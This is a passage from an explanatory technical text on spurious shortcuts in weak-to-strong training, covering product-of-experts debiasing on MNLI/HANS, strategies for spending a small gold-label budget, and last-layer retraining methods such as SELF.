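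The student does better on the minority group because it is no longer trained on wrong labels there, but hardly any of the kept examples show it the right ones. In majority pictures, the background and the bird indicate the same label, so a student can fit them using either one. It improves on counterexamples only if it already had some preference for the bird, which evidently came from the frozen pretrained backbones in these experiments. If a student's pretraining favoured the background, the remaining pictures would do little to change that.

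The selection also depends on the student's uncertainty about counterexamples. That uncertainty is plausible when the student relies partly on the background and partly on the bird, because the two point to different labels. A student that had fully adopted its teacher's overlap rule would be sure that every high-overlap pair was an entailment. The filter would then keep the counterexamples with their wrong labels, as a filter on the teacher's confidence does. Liu and colleagues did not test language models, so it is unknown how often this happens in text.

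The method needs no group labels for training, but its users must choose what share of examples to keep and the value of q. Liu and colleagues tried up to five shares and three values of q, and set aside a fifth of their balanced test pool for validation where they needed it. On Waterbirds, that is about 360 photographs, with about 90 from each group. Someone with that many balanced gold labels could also train the student on them directly.

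### Using the weak model as a guide to its own errors

With gold labels, researchers can see where the weak model is wrong and use those mistakes to train a better model. Sanh and colleagues did this with a method called product of experts. They first trained the weak model on gold labels and froze it. While training the main model, they added the two models' scores and computed the loss between the combined prediction and the gold label. They updated only the main model, which works alone after training.

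An example whose correct label is 1, in a task with two labels, shows why this helps. The weak model gives label 1 a score w, and the main model gives it a score m. The function σ converts a score to a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes about 98% and −4 becomes about 2%. Training pushes m up with a strength of 1 − σ(m + w).

| Weak model | w | Force when the main model is undecided (m = 0) | Force when it is 95% sure of the right label (m = 3) |
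|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and wrong | −4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sure and right | 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

When the weak model has low confidence, the main model trains as it would alone. When the weak model is confident and correct, the combined prediction is already correct, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the weak model is confident and wrong, the main model has to outweigh that prediction, so it keeps learning from the example even after it would answer correctly alone.

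In the example of 10,000 pairs, 4,500 high-overlap pairs are entailments and 500 are not. Under ordinary training, an undecided model gets a total force of 2,250 towards answering "entailment" on high overlap and 250 against it. If a guide gives "entailment" a score of 4 on each of these pairs, the totals become about 81 towards and 491 against, so the counterexamples outweigh the pairs that fit the rule by about six to one.

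This method works only with gold labels. If the weak model had produced the labels, its predictions would always match them, and the first row of the table would be empty. The main model would then learn mostly from examples on which the weak model was unsure. The method therefore cannot repair weak labels, but it can help train a strong model on any available gold labels.

The table shows results for BERT-base trained on MNLI with BERT-tiny as the guide. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over six runs.

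| Training | MNLI | HANS, pairs that fit the rule | HANS, counterexamples | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on counterexamples more than doubled but fell 17 points on pairs that fit the rule, so overall HANS accuracy rose by only about 6 points. Adding the ordinary loss recovered most of the MNLI accuracy and kept about half of the gain on counterexamples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning, on the pairs a simple model got wrong, reached 70.5% on HANS and 83.1% on MNLI, both slightly better than the product of experts alone.

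The benefit was smaller on other tests. On the rebalanced fact-checking test, the product of experts raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, while accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. On the hard part of MNLI, where cues in the hypothesis are less useful, the method made almost no difference.

A stronger guide made the results much worse. With BERT-medium (41.4 million parameters) as the guide, the main model scored 97% on the HANS counterexamples but 3% on the pairs that fit the rule and 28% on MNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the words overlapped. A stronger guide is confidently correct on more of the data, so the main model learns less from ordinary pairs and more from correcting the guide. Unlike a teacher, the guide should therefore be a model that has learned the shortcut and little else.

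### When the shortcut is already known

An earlier version of the method, from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), uses a hand-built guide given only features that express the shortcut, such as how many words the two sentences share. Sanh and colleagues list one of its results on HANS as 71.2% on the counterexamples and 64.7% on the pairs that fit the rule, an average of 67.9%. Their own method, which does not require knowing the shortcut, averaged 68.8%.

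Clark and colleagues also showed that adding the scores can overcorrect. They planted a cue in MNLI along with a second signal that showed whether the cue was reliable. On test examples where that signal marked the cue as unreliable, the main model gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, because it had learned to compensate in advance for the guide's mistakes. A variant in which the main model sets the guide's weight on each example raised the average to 34.5%.

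On some tasks, the main model in this variant learned to ignore its guide, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent that. Because they had no suitable validation data, they tuned the penalty on the test set, which makes the results for that version better than a user should expect.

They also tested a simpler method that gives an example more weight when the guide assigns less probability to its correct label. It failed on a cue that ruled out one of the three labels without showing which of the others was right. The guide gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal. The method needs at least a few examples where the cue clearly points to the wrong label.

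### Spending 200 gold labels

Someone who trains a student on weak labels may be able to pay for a few gold labels. If counterexamples make up 5% of the data, a random sample of 200 contains 10 on average, and usually between 4 and 16. If the teacher labels 6 of those 10 correctly, its true accuracy on counterexamples could easily be 45% or 75%. The sample therefore can't settle whether the teacher is wrong on more than half of them, and above that error rate the overlap rule fits the weak labels better than the real relation does. In MNLI, where counterexamples make up about 0.2% of the data, about two in three samples of 200 contain none, and finding 10 takes about 5,000 labels.

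Labeling examples on which the weak and strong models disagree is more efficient than labeling a random sample. Suppose the teacher has the error rates from the earlier example, and the strong model gets 60% of the counterexamples and 95% of the other pairs right, with errors independent of the teacher's. The models then disagree on about 1,010 of the 10,000 pairs, and about 300 of those are counterexamples. A sample of 200 disagreements would contain about 60 counterexamples, six times as many as a random sample of 200 from all the pairs.

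This sampling misses every counterexample that both models get wrong, here about 200 of the 500, and it finds almost none if the models share the shortcut completely. It also cannot measure the teacher's accuracy on counterexamples, because the teacher mislabeled nearly all of those it finds.

The comparison requires a strong model that has not already copied its teacher. Burns and colleagues found that students often learn the weak model's errors only later in training, so a copy of the student saved early, or the strong model before any training on weak labels, is a better choice than the finished student.

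If the shortcut is known, a user can search for its errors directly. McCoy and colleagues found that the overlap rule is wrong on 11% of the MNLI pairs it applies to, so 200 pairs drawn only from these would contain about 22 counterexamples. A random sample of 200 pairs from all of MNLI would usually contain none. The high-overlap sample also gives a fair estimate of the teacher's accuracy on pairs of that kind, unlike a sample of pairs on which the models disagree.

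Simply adding 60 correct labels to the training set may not be enough. In the example, the overlap rule matches 496 more weak labels than the real relation does. Correcting 60 of the wrong labels reduces that gap to 376, and the real relation fits better only if each corrected label counts about eight times. Sagawa and colleagues showed that extra weight loses its effect in a model large enough to memorise its training set, so using the correct labels in a separate final step may be safer.

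One such step is to refit only the last layer on a small balanced set. This worked well for the image models of Kirichenko and colleagues, though they trained those models on gold labels, not a teacher's. PAWS would probably need far more than 200 labels, since the models of Tu and colleagues still made errors after training on thousands of PAWS examples.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) presents SELF, a method that refits a model's last layer on examples where the finished model and a copy from earlier in its training disagree. These examples need no group labels. In the paper's experiments, choosing examples by disagreement worked better than choosing ones the model misclassified. The researchers still used a small set of group labels to choose the settings, so someone had to be able to recognise at least a few counterexamples.
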